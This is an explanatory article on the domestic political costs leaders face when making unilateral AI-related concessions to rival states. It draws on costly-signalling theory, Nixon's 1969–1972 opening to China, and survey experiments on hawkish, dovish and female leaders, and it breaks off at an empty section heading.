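# Domestic political costs to leaders who make unilateral AI concessions to rivals

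## How a concession costs a leader at home, and what the cost tells a rival

In international politics, a concession is something a leader gives a rival state or forgoes for the rival's benefit. It is unilateral when nothing guarantees a return. The leader may hope for one, and may have had hints that it is coming, but acts before receiving it. Opponents at home can then accuse the leader of weakness, and the accusation can lose the leader votes, defeat a treaty or end a career. The domestic political cost of a concession is the sum of these losses, which can range from a few points in the polls to removal from office.

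The prospect of serious political damage at home can stop leaders from making offers that would have left both countries safer. But when a rival sees a leader suffer for an offer, it has a reason to think the leader means it. The damage may therefore help with what scholars of international relations call reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit or attack it. Whether political damage mostly blocks good offers or mostly makes them believable is an old question about arms control, and it now applies to artificial intelligence because the United States and China each worry that the side that holds back will fall behind.

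Leaders can make three kinds of concession over AI. The first is AI restraint, in which a state slows or limits its own AI development or military use of AI, or opens it to inspection. For example, a government might cap the size of training runs or admit foreign inspectors to a data centre. The second is loosening export controls, which are a government's limits on sales abroad. In AI, these apply mainly to advanced chips and the tools for making them. The third is agreeing to hold talks or accept common rules.

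Restraint gives up the most, since a state that slows its own AI work falls behind every competitor, not only the rival it wants to reassure. It is also easy to reverse and hard for outsiders to see. Chip exports are harder to undo, because a later government can stop future shipments but cannot recall chips that have already shipped. A leader who agrees to talks gives up almost nothing material, and the damage at home is mainly political, as opponents complain that the rival has gained standing or time.

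Chip sales are an ambiguous gesture. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that a state watching a rival's behaviour often cannot tell which goal is driving it. A government that licenses chip exports may want better relations, or it may want revenue for its chipmakers. If Washington would have made the sale anyway, Beijing has little reason to become less wary because of it.

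### Who can make a leader pay

In a democracy, voters ultimately decide whether to remove a leader, a power political scientists call electoral accountability. But elections are infrequent, and others can act sooner. A rival in the leader's own party can mount a challenge for the nomination, and the other party's candidate can campaign on the claim that the leader is soft. Legislators can refuse to ratify an agreement (in the United States a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate) or pass a law that forbids the concession. Generals can testify against it, leak information to undermine it or delay carrying it out, and in some countries they can remove the leader. Where voters can't remove leaders, the danger comes from the party, military and security elites whose support keeps the leader in power. The scholar Andrew Bowen uses the term domestic political vulnerability for the risk to leaders'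 own positions when they act against powerful groups at home.

The hawk's advantage is the claim that a leader known for favouring confrontation with rivals (a hawk) suffers less political damage at home than one known for favouring cooperation (a dove) when both make the same concession. Researchers have tested this claim in survey experiments.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out the usual explanation for why hawks can make peace with less political damage than doves. Leaders have intelligence reports and specialist advice that voters lack. When a dove proposes a rapprochement (establishing working relations with a former rival), voters cannot tell whether conditions really favour it or whether the dove would have proposed it regardless. Hawks dislike such deals, so if even a hawk wants one, voters infer that it is probably sound. Hawks also have a cruder electoral motive,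 since making peace moves them towards the middle of the electorate, whereas a dove who makes peace confirms what critics already suspected.

Goldfien argues that a hawk's advantage should fade where voters cannot remove the leader. The elites who can remove an autocrat tend to know foreign affairs well, and autocrats often rely on them for information, so they can judge whether a deal is wise without relying on a hawk's reputation. Goldfien therefore expects hawks to be the better peacemakers in democracies and doves in autocracies. The evidence is two pairs of leaders, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both pairs joined an elected hawk with an unelected dove, and both succeeded, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often such pairings fail. The argument also doesn't settle how severely elites punish a leader for a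 concession, since a general who understands why it makes sense may still resent what it does to the army's budget.

### Why this is not an audience cost

The domestic cost of a concession is easy to confuse with the better-known idea of an audience cost, which is the loss a leader suffers for making a public threat or commitment and then abandoning it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), by the political scientist James Fearon, models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. This makes threats more believable, because a leader who was bluffing would not want to let the cost grow. Fearon concluded that democracies, with their stronger domestic audiences, should be able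 to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

Voters may object to a concession even when the leader has threatened nobody. They object to the concession itself, and would do so just as much if the leader had promised it all along. Only a leader who first vowed never to give way also loses support for breaking their word.

Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost they will incur only if they fail to follow through, and audience costs are the standard example. They sink costs when they incur them beforehand, for instance by mobilising troops. Tying hands suits leaders who intend to follow through, because they never incur the cost. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

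Yoder doubts that a leader can make a promise of restraint binding by announcing it in public and inviting voters to punish a breach. Hawkish publics are common, and they have no wish to punish a leader for reversing a concession to a rival. Some experiments have found that audience costs, the penalties voters impose for breaking a public commitment, are weaker for assurances than for threats. Others have found none for assurances, and two experiments that did seem to find them failed to replicate. If Yoder is right, voters punish the leader for making the concession and may be grateful when the leader reverses it. A leader who wants the rival's trust must then rely mostly on costs that come at the start, which even leaders who keep their promises bear. Yoder thinks this is one reason states find it harder to reassure a rival than to frighten one.

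### A worked example

A costly signal is an act that a sincere sender would find worth its cost and an insincere one would not. It works because the cost would deter an insincere sender, however small the cost is to a sincere one.

Suppose a leader can offer to limit the military use of AI. A sincere leader values a lasting thaw in relations at 10. A deceptive leader wants to lull the rival while the country's own laboratories race ahead, and values that at 6. Making no offer is worth 0 to either type. Both expect the rival to respond to the offer, and both would face the same domestic political cost, c, because critics at home object to the offer whatever the motive. So each type makes the offer if the value it places on the outcome exceeds c. The rival cannot tell which type it faces and initially believes there is a 30% chance that the leader is sincere.

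Bayes' rule gives the belief that the rival should hold after seeing an offer:

belief = (0.3 × s) / (0.3 × s + 0.7 × d)

Here s is the probability that a sincere leader makes the offer and d the probability that a deceiver does.

If c is 4, the sincere leader gains 6 and the deceiver gains 2, so both make the offer. Then s and d are both 1, and the rival's belief stays at 0.3 divided by 1, or 30%. If c is 8, the sincere leader still gains 2, but the deceiver would lose 2 even if the rival fully believed the offer, so the deceiver stays silent. With d at 0, an offer raises the rival's belief to 100%. The rival can also infer from silence that the leader is a deceiver, since a sincere leader would have made the offer. If c is 12, neither type makes the offer, so the rival's belief stays at 30% and a sincere leader goes unrecognised.

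| Domestic price | Who makes the offer | Rival's belief after an offer | Rival's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Both types | 30% | Silence does not occur |
| Between 6 and 10 | Only the sincere leader | 100% | 0% |
| Above 10 | Nobody | No offer occurs | 30% |

In practice, the political cost c does not separate sincere leaders from deceivers so cleanly, because no leader knows it in advance. If the cost is 8 but one deceiver in five underestimates it and makes the offer, the rival's belief that the leader is sincere rises from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), about 68%. The offer is strong evidence of sincerity, but a prudent rival would still keep some defences.

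This reasoning depends on the assumption that a sincere leader values the result of the concession more (10) than a deceiver does (6). *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives the general condition that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. Suppose instead that the deceiver values lulling the rival at 14. Then no political cost would deter deceivers without also deterring sincere leaders. At any cost between 10 and 14, only deceivers would make the offer, so the rival should take it as proof of bad faith. This is a realistic concern with AI, because a leader who believed that one more year's lead would settle the rivalry for good might value that year more than any improvement in relations. Yoder makes a similar point about rising powers, which have strong reasons to behave well while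 they are weak and to stop later.

In Kydd's fuller model, the cost comes from the rival, not from home. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes it as a two-round game in which each state chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type loses 1 if the other side exploits it and gets 0 if both defect. When each side starts with 30% trust, these payoffs separate benign states from hostile ones only if the first round matters between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. If the first round matters less than that, hostile states may cooperate at first and wait for the larger gain in the second, and if it matters more, benign states won't risk cooperating. At 10% trust, the range narrows to between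 0.2 and 0.25.

Sceptics call this the Goldilocks problem and argue that the stakes are almost always too low or too high. Kydd replies that some suitable range always exists. Judging by those figures, both are partly right. The range never disappears, but deeply distrustful rivals would need some luck for the stakes to fall within it.

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with people in a laboratory. Cooperation reassured players most at middling stakes, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players with considerable doubt, and low initial trust weakened reassurance more than the model predicts. Leaders with intelligence services might judge signals better or worse than laboratory players did. Still, there is little reason to expect one risky offer to raise a real rival's trust from 30% to 100%.

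### Cheap offers and fatal ones

Leaders try to reduce c by trading on a hawkish reputation, negotiating in secret or surrounding the concession with tough language. Each tactic helps at home but may spoil the signal to the rival. Suppose the same offer would cost a dove 8 and a hawk 4. The dove's offer raises the rival's belief that the leader is sincere to 100%, while the hawk's leaves it at 30% because a deceitful hawk would have made the same offer.

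Lowering the political cost of a concession weakens the signal only if the cost falls below what a deceptive leader would accept. A cut from 12 to 8, for example, produces an informative offer where there would have been none. Rivals also care whether a leader can deliver. Goldfien argues that foreign governments like dealing with elected hawks because hawks can win their public's support. A rival might reasonably prefer a leader with uncertain motives who can deliver to a clearly sincere one who cannot.

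Secret talks are a special case because they can leak. Suppose a leader would face a political cost of 9 if the talks came out. If the leader puts the chance of that at one in three, the expected cost is 3, which a deceiver would accept. At four in five, the expected cost is 7.2, and only a sincere leader goes ahead. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo calls this mechanism "tying hands behind closed doors". Yoder objects to the label because a leader risks exposure whether or not the promise is kept, which makes the risk more like a cost sunk at the outset.

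At the other extreme, a political cost high enough to remove the leader may also end the promise. Fearon saw this as a general weakness of long-term commitments, since leaders and circumstances change and a successor is not bound as the predecessor was. Suppose the rival is certain that a leader is sincere but gives that leader only even odds of staying in office, and expects any successor to cancel the deal. The rival then sees only a 50% chance that the promise will last. In the worked example, a cost slightly above 6 is enough to deter every deceiver, and any higher cost puts the leader at more risk without giving the rival more information. How much a leader's fall matters depends on the concession, because a successor can lift a pause in training but can't take back chips that have already been delivered.

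### When the bill arrives

Some of the political damage from a concession comes at once, as hostile headlines, a cabinet resignation or a lost vote, and the rival can see it. Some comes only if the rival exploits the concession or gives nothing in return. Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, studied leaders of rival states between 1950 and 1990 and found that those whose rivals did not reciprocate their cooperation were more likely to lose office than those who took a harder line.

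Like an audience cost, a loss of this second sort comes later and only if something triggers it, but the trigger is the rival's conduct rather than the leader's own, so making the offer gives the rival some power over the leader's career. The loss can therefore serve as a signal only through the risk that the leader perceives when making the offer. Suppose exploitation would mean a loss of 24 for the leader and destroy the value of the offer. If the leader puts the chance of exploitation at one in four, a sincere leader expects to gain 7.5 and lose 6, while a deceiver expects to gain 4.5 and lose 6, so only the sincere leader makes the offer. At one in ten both would make it, and at one in two neither would. The offer is therefore most informative when the leader has real but moderate grounds for fearing the rival.

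*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs are certain but come later, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come at once, but the sender can recover them by following through. A leader who loses support on announcing a concession, and hopes to regain it if relations with the rival improve, bears something close to a reducible cost, though the recovery also depends on the rival. In Quek's experiments, the other three types of cost added to credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek worked mainly with threats, so applying the result to concessions is a guess. If it does carry over, a leader who risks a few bad weeks in the polls may gain some credibility with the rival, provided the rival can see how the leader hopes to recover that support.

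The leaders who have made concessions to rivals, from Richard Nixon to Xi Jinping, answered to very different people, and a rival may believe an offer for reasons that have nothing to do with its domestic price, such as inspections or satellite photographs. Four questions keep the comparison honest:

1. Who imposed the price, and did it fall at once or only after the rival had responded?
2. How did the leader try to lower it?
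3. Did the leader survive in office, and did the concession survive the leader?
4. Did the rival know about the price, and believe the offer because of it?

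## Nixon's opening to China, 1969–1972

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States had no diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China. Washington recognised Chiang Kai-shek's Republic of China on Taiwan, a treaty ally that also held China's seat at the United Nations. Nixon had built his career on fighting communism, yet in February 1972 he went to Beijing as Mao Zedong's guest. "Only Nixon could go to China" has since become popular shorthand for the hawk's advantage.

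### Small steps, 1969–1971

Nixon's first concessions were so minor that few Americans noticed them, and he asked for nothing in return. *U.S. China Policy* (1969), a White House file that the CIA later declassified, gives the dates. In July 1969 the State Department let American tourists buy up to $100 worth of Chinese goods. In December it lifted that limit and let American-owned firms abroad trade with China in non-strategic goods. During 1970 it opened travel to China for any legitimate purpose, and Nixon approved the sale of 80 Italian trucks with American parts. By June 1971 the White House had published lists of goods that Americans could trade with China under a general licence.

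The officials who drew up the 1971 measures did not expect much trade to follow. They wrote that the measures were meant to show that the American wish for better relations was genuine. No new law was needed, so Congress had no bill to reject. Nixon also removed some military irritants. According to the summary of the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*, he cut back reconnaissance flights over the mainland and, in September 1969, ended the navy's patrol of the Taiwan Strait despite vigorous protests from Taipei.

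These steps did Nixon little political harm at home. The officials worried more about Chiang, and warned that the full set of measures might cause a crisis with Taiwan. The steps were weak signals of sincerity, because an administration that only wanted to unsettle Moscow could have relaxed the same rules. Beijing responded anyway, and in February 1970 its diplomats in Warsaw invited an American envoy to China. The American invasion of Cambodia that spring interrupted the contacts, and Nixon revived them in October through Yahya Khan, the president of Pakistan. In April 1971 China invited an American table tennis team, and Premier Zhou Enlai sent word through Yahya that Nixon himself would be welcome. Nixon accepted on 10 May in *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai* (1971), and proposed that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, come first and in secret.

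### The secret trip, the UN vote and the communiqué

Kissinger visited Beijing in secret from 9 to 11 July 1971. In *My Talks with Chou En-lai*, Kissinger (1971) told Nixon that the secrecy had worried his hosts, who wondered whether he was ashamed to acknowledge meeting them. Zhou pressed him on Taiwan, and Kissinger linked the American forces there to the war in Vietnam. When Zhou suggested that Nixon visit in the summer of 1972, Kissinger objected that a summit so close to the election might look like a campaign gesture, and Zhou moved it to the spring. Nixon announced the visit on 15 July.

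Taiwan was the first to suffer from the opening. The United States had opposed giving Beijing the UN seat at Taiwan's expense, but in October 1971 the General Assembly seated Beijing and expelled Chiang's delegates. Kissinger, who was on his way home from a second trip to Beijing at the time, blamed Secretary of State William Rogers for mishandling the vote, though his own trip probably didn't help the American case.

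Nixon arrived in China on 21 February 1972, and the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué on the 27th. In it, both declared that they wanted normal relations, more trade and more contact between their peoples. On Taiwan, the United States affirmed that its ultimate goal was to withdraw its forces, and it committed to reducing them as tension in the area eased.

Nixon went further in private. According to the American record in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972), he endorsed five principles, the first being that Taiwan is part of China. He also promised to withdraw two thirds of the American forces on the island as the war in Southeast Asia ended, regardless of what the two governments said in public. He told Zhou that he had already decided what to do and that his problem was what he could say about it.

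### The conservative revolt

The July announcement turned conservative grumbling into open opposition. William F. Buckley, the editor of *National Review*, had given Nixon valuable help in the 1968 campaign. He called a meeting of leading conservatives at his Manhattan townhouse, and they became known as the Manhattan Twelve. The American Conservative's *When Conservatives Tried to Throw Out Richard Nixon* names William Rusher, James Burnham and Frank Meyer among them, along with staff from the American Conservative Union and Young Americans for Freedom. The group declared that it was suspending its support for the president. It objected that his concession to China was unilateral. Its statement, as the Associated Press reported it, complained that Nixon had made his overtures "in the absence of any public concession" by Beijing.

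William Loeb, publisher of New Hampshire's most widely read newspaper, soon joined them, calling the planned visit immoral and insane. Young Americans for Freedom, which could supply student volunteers, also voted at its convention to suspend its support for Nixon, according to the Ripon Society (1971), a club of liberal Republicans.

China was only one of their complaints. Time's *The Right Wing v. Nixon*, published that August, also listed welfare reform, defence cuts and deficit spending, and described China as the final straw for many. This makes the electoral damage from the opening hard to isolate. John Ashbrook, the Ohio congressman who challenged Nixon for the Republican nomination, ran under the slogan "No Left Turns", and some of his voters must have cared more about wage and price controls than about China.

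Ashbrook entered the race on 29 December 1971, hoping for 10% in the New Hampshire primary. He won 9.7% on 7 March 1972, eight days after Nixon left China, when anger over the trip should have been fresh. Nixon took just over 67%, and Pete McCloskey, a liberal congressman from California, took 19.8%, so the challenger on Nixon's left won about twice as many votes as the one on his right. Ashbrook's best result was 9.8% in California, or about 224,000 votes. He withdrew on 7 June and endorsed Nixon in August "with great reluctance".

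Conservatives tried to make the most of these figures. The Ripon Society (1972), which thought Ashbrook's showing generally unimpressive, reported that the weekly *Human Events* took his candidacy as a sign that Nixon might lose New York and California. In November Nixon won about 61% of the national vote and every state except Massachusetts. John Schmitz, a congressman and member of the far-right John Birch Society, ran as a third-party candidate and received a little over 1%.

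The wider public did not share the conservatives' anger. *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* (Kafura, 2022) reports that 70% of Americans wanted friendlier relations with communist China in May 1971, two months before the announcement, that 66% thought the planned visit a good thing in July, and that 70% rated it positively in August 1972. Gallup's *Nixon China Visit Game Changer* reports that in March 1972, just after Nixon's return, 68% expected the trip to be very or fairly effective in improving world peace. The questions differ too much to measure any change in opinion, but the polls don't suggest that Nixon had to defy the public.

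Americans were less sure about Taiwan. In August 1971, 26% wanted to put relations with Beijing first, 25% preferred to protect relations with Taiwan, and 29% thought both equally important. Although a visit was popular, visibly sacrificing Taiwan might not have been.

Nixon did make concessions to conservatives, mostly in other areas of policy. In December 1971 Vice President Spiro Agnew promised Buckley and Rusher a substantially larger defence budget. Later that month Patrick Buchanan, a Nixon speechwriter, passed on further offers on the condition that Ashbrook stay out of the race, including a promise to keep Agnew on the ticket. Nixon kept these promises even after Ashbrook ran. The American Conservative, which admires Ashbrook, also credits the revolt with Nixon's veto of a national childcare bill, though he may have had other reasons for it. None of the gains the magazine lists changed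 China policy.

### How Nixon kept the price low

Nixon's anti-communist record protected him, as even his critics admitted. One of them, Schmitz, told Time that a man with a reputation for rising early can sleep until eleven. W. Clement Stone, Nixon's largest donor in 1968, defended the policy change as good sense. His support mattered because the revolt relied mainly on withholding money and volunteers.

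The rebels also lacked a leader with a large following. George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, was anti-communist enough, but his economic populism and his views on race put off many conservatives. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, was the obvious candidate, but he discouraged efforts to draft him and took a conciliatory line on China. Nixon sent him to Taipei as his envoy. The biographer James Mann, quoted in China Business Intelligence's *The Governor and the Generalissimo*, argues that the mission protected Nixon by showing that the country's most prominent conservative would not oppose the opening. The same article traces Reagan's support to a briefing in August 1971, at which officials told him that China was tying down 140 Soviet divisions.

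That briefing shows how the Soviet Union helped Nixon at home. He could present a concession to one communist power as a way of weakening a stronger one, an argument that hawks could accept. The Vietnam War also helped, because Nixon was hard to portray as surrendering to communism while he was still fighting it there. The war made it easier to justify withdrawing troops from Taiwan too, since those who had come to support the war would have a reason to leave when it ended. Nixon hoped that Beijing would help him end the war, but according to the State Department summary, Kissinger's attempts to have the Chinese influence North Vietnam had little effect.

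Secrecy shielded Nixon from domestic opposition in two ways. Until July 1971, opponents didn't know there was an opening to attack. The departments of State and Defense spent months debating China policy without knowing that the White House was arranging direct contact, and Taiwan's friends in Congress knew no more. By the time Nixon announced the trip, he had already accepted the invitation, and opponents had to argue against a popular summit that was already planned. After the announcement, secrecy hid what he was conceding. Nixon told Zhou that nobody outside a small White House circle had seen the 500 pages of transcripts from Kissinger's visits, and that even Rogers had received only a sanitised version. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker argues that Nixon and Kissinger promised more than they believed Americans would readily accept, and relied on secrecy and public excitement to cover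 it. On this view, Nixon suffered little political damage at home partly because the public never saw the whole concession.

Kissinger and Zhou negotiated the communiqué's Taiwan clause on 25 February. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), Kissinger said that Washington meant to withdraw 3,000 troops from Taiwan within a year, about 40% of the total, and wanted to present the cut to Congress as a unilateral American decision. He explained that if the communiqué promised the cut with no Chinese concession in return, critics would say Beijing had tricked the Americans. The withdrawal would look less like a bad bargain if Washington announced it as its own idea.

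### Could only Nixon have gone?

The adage that only Nixon could go to China began as Nixon's own account of himself. In the American notes of his meeting with Mao, *Memo of Convo, Monday, February 21, 1972* (1972), he says that those on the right can do what those on the left only talk about. Tucker considers the idea a myth that he and Kissinger cultivated. She points out that polls in the mid-1960s already showed considerable support for more contact with Beijing, and that the China lobby, the loose coalition that had defended Taiwan's interests in Washington, was falling apart by the time Nixon took office. White House records show that Nixon worried a member of Congress would reach Beijing before him, and he asked the Chinese not to let other politicians upstage him. Tucker thinks someone else would almost certainly have gone if he had not.

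President Eisenhower's experience suggests that a reputation for toughness was not enough to change China policy. In 1954 Eisenhower, a Republican and former supreme commander, privately favoured trade with China. He complained that many in Congress wanted to "crucify" anyone who argued for it, and he let the matter drop, partly because he cared more about relations with Moscow. By 1971 the politics of the issue had changed, which helped Nixon at least as much as his record did.

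Still, a Democratic president would probably have suffered more political damage by going first. In its last year, Lyndon Johnson's Democratic administration had considered and rejected many of the trade and travel measures that Nixon adopted in 1969. Nixon had often attacked Democrats as soft on communism, and a Democratic president who opened relations with China would have faced him, or someone like him, in opposition. Reagan would also have had less reason to stay quiet.

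Goldfien's explanation of the hawk's advantage, that voters trust a deal more when a hawk backs it, only partly fits Nixon's opening to China. Most voters wanted better relations before Nixon announced anything, so they hardly needed his endorsement. His record seems to have mattered most to conservative politicians and donors, who had to decide how hard to fight him. The opening therefore suggests that other presidents could have gone to China, but that a dove would have suffered more political damage than Nixon did. This is a weaker claim than the adage that only Nixon could go, and even it rests on one president and no comparable dove, which is why researchers later turned to survey experiments.

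### What Beijing made of the risk

Nixon warned Zhou Enlai that the wrong words on Taiwan could bring together an "unholy alliance" of the far right and the friends of Moscow and India. Their attacks might force him to make a strong public statement in favour of Taiwan, which would make his chosen policy harder to carry out. He worried that this backlash would lead to an audience cost, because he would then have to break a public pledge at home to keep a private one made in Beijing.

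*Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses these talks as the first test of the theory that the risk of exposure can make a secret promise believable. Beijing could have exposed Nixon's promises, and Zhou clearly understood how much that would hurt Nixon. On the last day of the visit, Zhou said that China was not rushing to use Nixon's opponents to settle every question and embarrass him. China also made concessions on the wording, and Kissinger admitted that it had made the bigger ones.

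This shows that Beijing wanted to protect Nixon, but not that it trusted him because he was vulnerable. A president who wanted softer wording for its own sake would have told Zhou the same thing, and Nixon conceded that his plea might sound self-serving. Exposing him would also have wrecked an opening that Beijing badly wanted, so the threat of exposure was never very strong.

The order of events also counts against the theory as an explanation of why Beijing agreed to talk. China invited an envoy in February 1970 and Nixon himself in April 1971, before the Manhattan Twelve had met and before Nixon had suffered any noticeable political damage. Chinese leaders already had a reason to talk, because they feared the Soviet Union. After border clashes with Soviet troops, Zhou told Chinese officials to prepare for war, and people dug air-raid tunnels under Beijing. The Wire China's *The Road to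 Beijing* (2021) quotes Marshal Chen Yi's advice to exploit the conflict between Washington and Moscow and seek a breakthrough with the Americans. Kissinger returned from his first trip convinced that the Chinese saw the United States as a counterweight to Moscow.

Beijing therefore most needed to believe that Washington would not side with Moscow against it. It didn't need to think Nixon well-meaning, and Nixon told Zhou that friendship alone could not sustain the relationship. The Americans had better evidence that they would not side with Moscow than the president's trouble with conservatives. They kept the Chinese informed about arms talks with Moscow and, during the February visit, gave them detailed intelligence on Soviet military deployments. An administration plotting with the Soviets would have had good reason to withhold such material. Even Nixon's reputation may have reassured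 Beijing on this point. When Mao told him "I like rightists", Kissinger added that the American left was pro-Soviet.

Beijing's confidence in Nixon had a limit because he could not bind his successors. He promised Zhou that he would withdraw American forces from Taiwan in his second term, and the Taipei Times (2023) criticizes him for hiding this promise from the American public. He resigned over Watergate in August 1974 without fulfilling it. Ashbrook had been among the first House Republicans to call for his impeachment. The rapprochement outlived Nixon's presidency and Zhou's political troubles after the opening, but the two countries did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979, under a Democratic president.

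## Survey experiments on hawks and doves who make peace offers

A survey experiment can compare reactions to a hawk and a dove who make the same peace offer, a comparison that Nixon's opening to China lacks. Researchers describe the offer to two groups of people, telling one that a hawk made it and the other that a dove did. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, any large difference in the reactions should come from the leader's reputation.

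### Why voters might trust a hawk's offer

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models why unlikely parties sometimes carry out big changes, as when populists liberalise markets or hawks make peace. In the model, voters know less than the government, which can't simply tell them what it knows because they are also unsure of its ideology. They therefore find a peace offer more convincing from a hawk. Under some conditions, a government's chances of re-election rise the more its proposal departs from what voters expect of it.

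Suppose, using invented numbers, that conditions favour peace with a rival in 40% of cases, and that only the leader can tell which. A dove makes an offer in every favourable case and in 80% of unfavourable ones. A hawk makes an offer in half of the favourable cases and in 5% of the unfavourable ones. Voters who see the dove's offer should put the chance that it is wise at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 45%, barely above the 40% they started with. After the hawk's offer, they should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 87%. But this hawk makes no offer in half of the favourable cases, so doves may still make peace more often, even if hawks win domestic support for each offer more easily.

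The argument works only for certain disputes. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) separates issues of information, on which everyone could agree if they knew the facts, from issues of values, on which agreement is impossible. Whether China would keep a bargain is a question of information, and voters can learn something about it from a hawk's support for the bargain. Whether the United States should deal with a communist government at all is closer to a question of values, which may be why Nixon's endorsement did so little to persuade the Manhattan Twelve.

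The other explanation is that a hawk who makes peace looks moderate, so voters learn about the leader rather than the policy.

Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that interact over two periods, each unsure at the start whether the other wants to cooperate. In one state, voters choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party after seeing how the first period went. If the rival exploited an offer, voters will want a hawk in charge for the second period. A dove who made the offer is then likely to lose office, whereas a hawk who made it is already the kind of leader they want. Moderate hawks are the most promising peacemakers in the model, because extreme hawks won't take the risk and doves may not stay in office long enough to build on early cooperation.

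These explanations predict different reactions once voters know how the rival responded. If a hawk's reputation matters only as evidence that the offer was wise, it should matter less once the outcome gives voters better evidence, and a dove whose offer succeeded should get nearly as much credit as a hawk. Schultz's reasoning implies that doves suffer most after a failure. But if voters mainly want a moderate, a dove should trail a hawk even after a success, because an extreme dove would have made the same offer and so it doesn't show that the leader is moderate.

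### Withdrawing from the Arctic

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested these ideas with a survey experiment. They had already described it in an article about Donald Trump's planned summit with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un (Mattes and Weeks 2018). In April and May 2017, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Everyone read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027. The researchers randomly varied his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove.

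Respondents then read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic had become a flash point. Half learned that Richards had removed troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had left existing policy alone. The researchers asked whether people approved of how he was doing his job, and why. Those who had read about the gesture then learned either that China had responded with friendship or that it had taken advantage of the gesture, and they rated Richards again.

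| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in disapproval after the gesture, compared with existing policy | 12 points | 35 points |
| If China responded with friendship | Approval rose | Still penalised |
| If China took advantage | Penalised | Penalised significantly more |

The gesture therefore hurt both kinds of president, but it hurt the dove almost three times as much. Mattes and Weeks measure the hawk's advantage as the difference between the two increases:

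hawk's advantage = (dove's disapproval with the gesture − without it) − (hawk's disapproval with the gesture − without it) = 35 − 12 = 23 points

With about 300 people in each of the four groups, sampling error alone could move that figure by up to about 11 points either way. The advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The 23 points measure the difference in how much support each president lost by making the gesture, not the difference in how popular they ended up. A dove who keeps troops in place is also acting against type, and voters may admire that. Blair and Schwartz (2021), in *The Gendered Peace Premium*, give the example of Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, whose 2003 speech to the United Nations on Iraq was credible because he was a relative dove. Part of the dove's 35-point loss may therefore be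 a lost bonus for unexpected toughness, but a dove who makes an offer still loses that support.

In the follow-up questions, Mattes and Weeks found support for two explanations. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Respondents penalized the dove even when China reciprocated, which is hard to explain if they cared only about whether the offer had been wise. They may have thought the dove had been lucky, or that China's friendliness would not last. Still, the result suggests that some were judging what kind of president they had, and would have rated a dove lower whatever China did.

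A hawk who expects a friendly response can hope to gain approval by making an offer, since a hawk's success was the only outcome in the experiment that raised a president's standing. A dove loses support whether or not the rival responds well. A hawk interested only in popularity might therefore make a peace offer, but a dove with the same motive never would. By the logic of costly signals, this should make a dove's offer more convincing to a rival who understands the other country's politics.

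### Women who propose peace

Voters often know little about a leader's foreign policy record and may fall back on stereotypes. A common one is that women favour cooperation and are less suited to handling military crises. Blair and Schwartz reasoned that voters would therefore doubt a woman's peace proposal as they would a dove's, because she would seem to be following her inclinations.

Two survey experiments used representative samples of Americans. One varied the leader's gender and party, and whether the leader kept a fairly hard line towards a distrusted adversary or tried conciliation. The penalty for pursuing peace was between 11.5 and 14.5 percentage points larger for women than for men, though success could shrink it. Respondents also thought the same policy served the national interest less well when a woman proposed it.

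In the other experiment, Blair and Schwartz also told people whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. If gender matters because voters use it to guess how much a leader wants peace, telling them the leader's stance should make gender matter less. The extra penalty for women did narrow to respondents from the opposing party, whether Democrats or Republicans, but among them it was still 9 to 14 points. The hawk's advantage appeared again, even after accounting for gender. This replication is important because the evidence would otherwise come only from the 2017 experiment, which used one fictional male leader.

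The penalty gives women in office a reason to avoid peace offers. Blair and Schwartz quote Barnett Rubin, an American official who worked on Afghanistan, as saying that Hillary Clinton was very reluctant to move towards peace with the Taliban because a woman who wanted to be president could leave no doubt that she was tough. This is one colleague's reading of her motives, but it is consistent with the experiments. In earlier work, the same researchers found that the public punishes women less than men for threatening force against an aggressor, but more for failing to carry out a threat. A woman who talks tough to protect herself may therefore face a larger audience cost than a man if she later backs down.

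### How the rival's public responds

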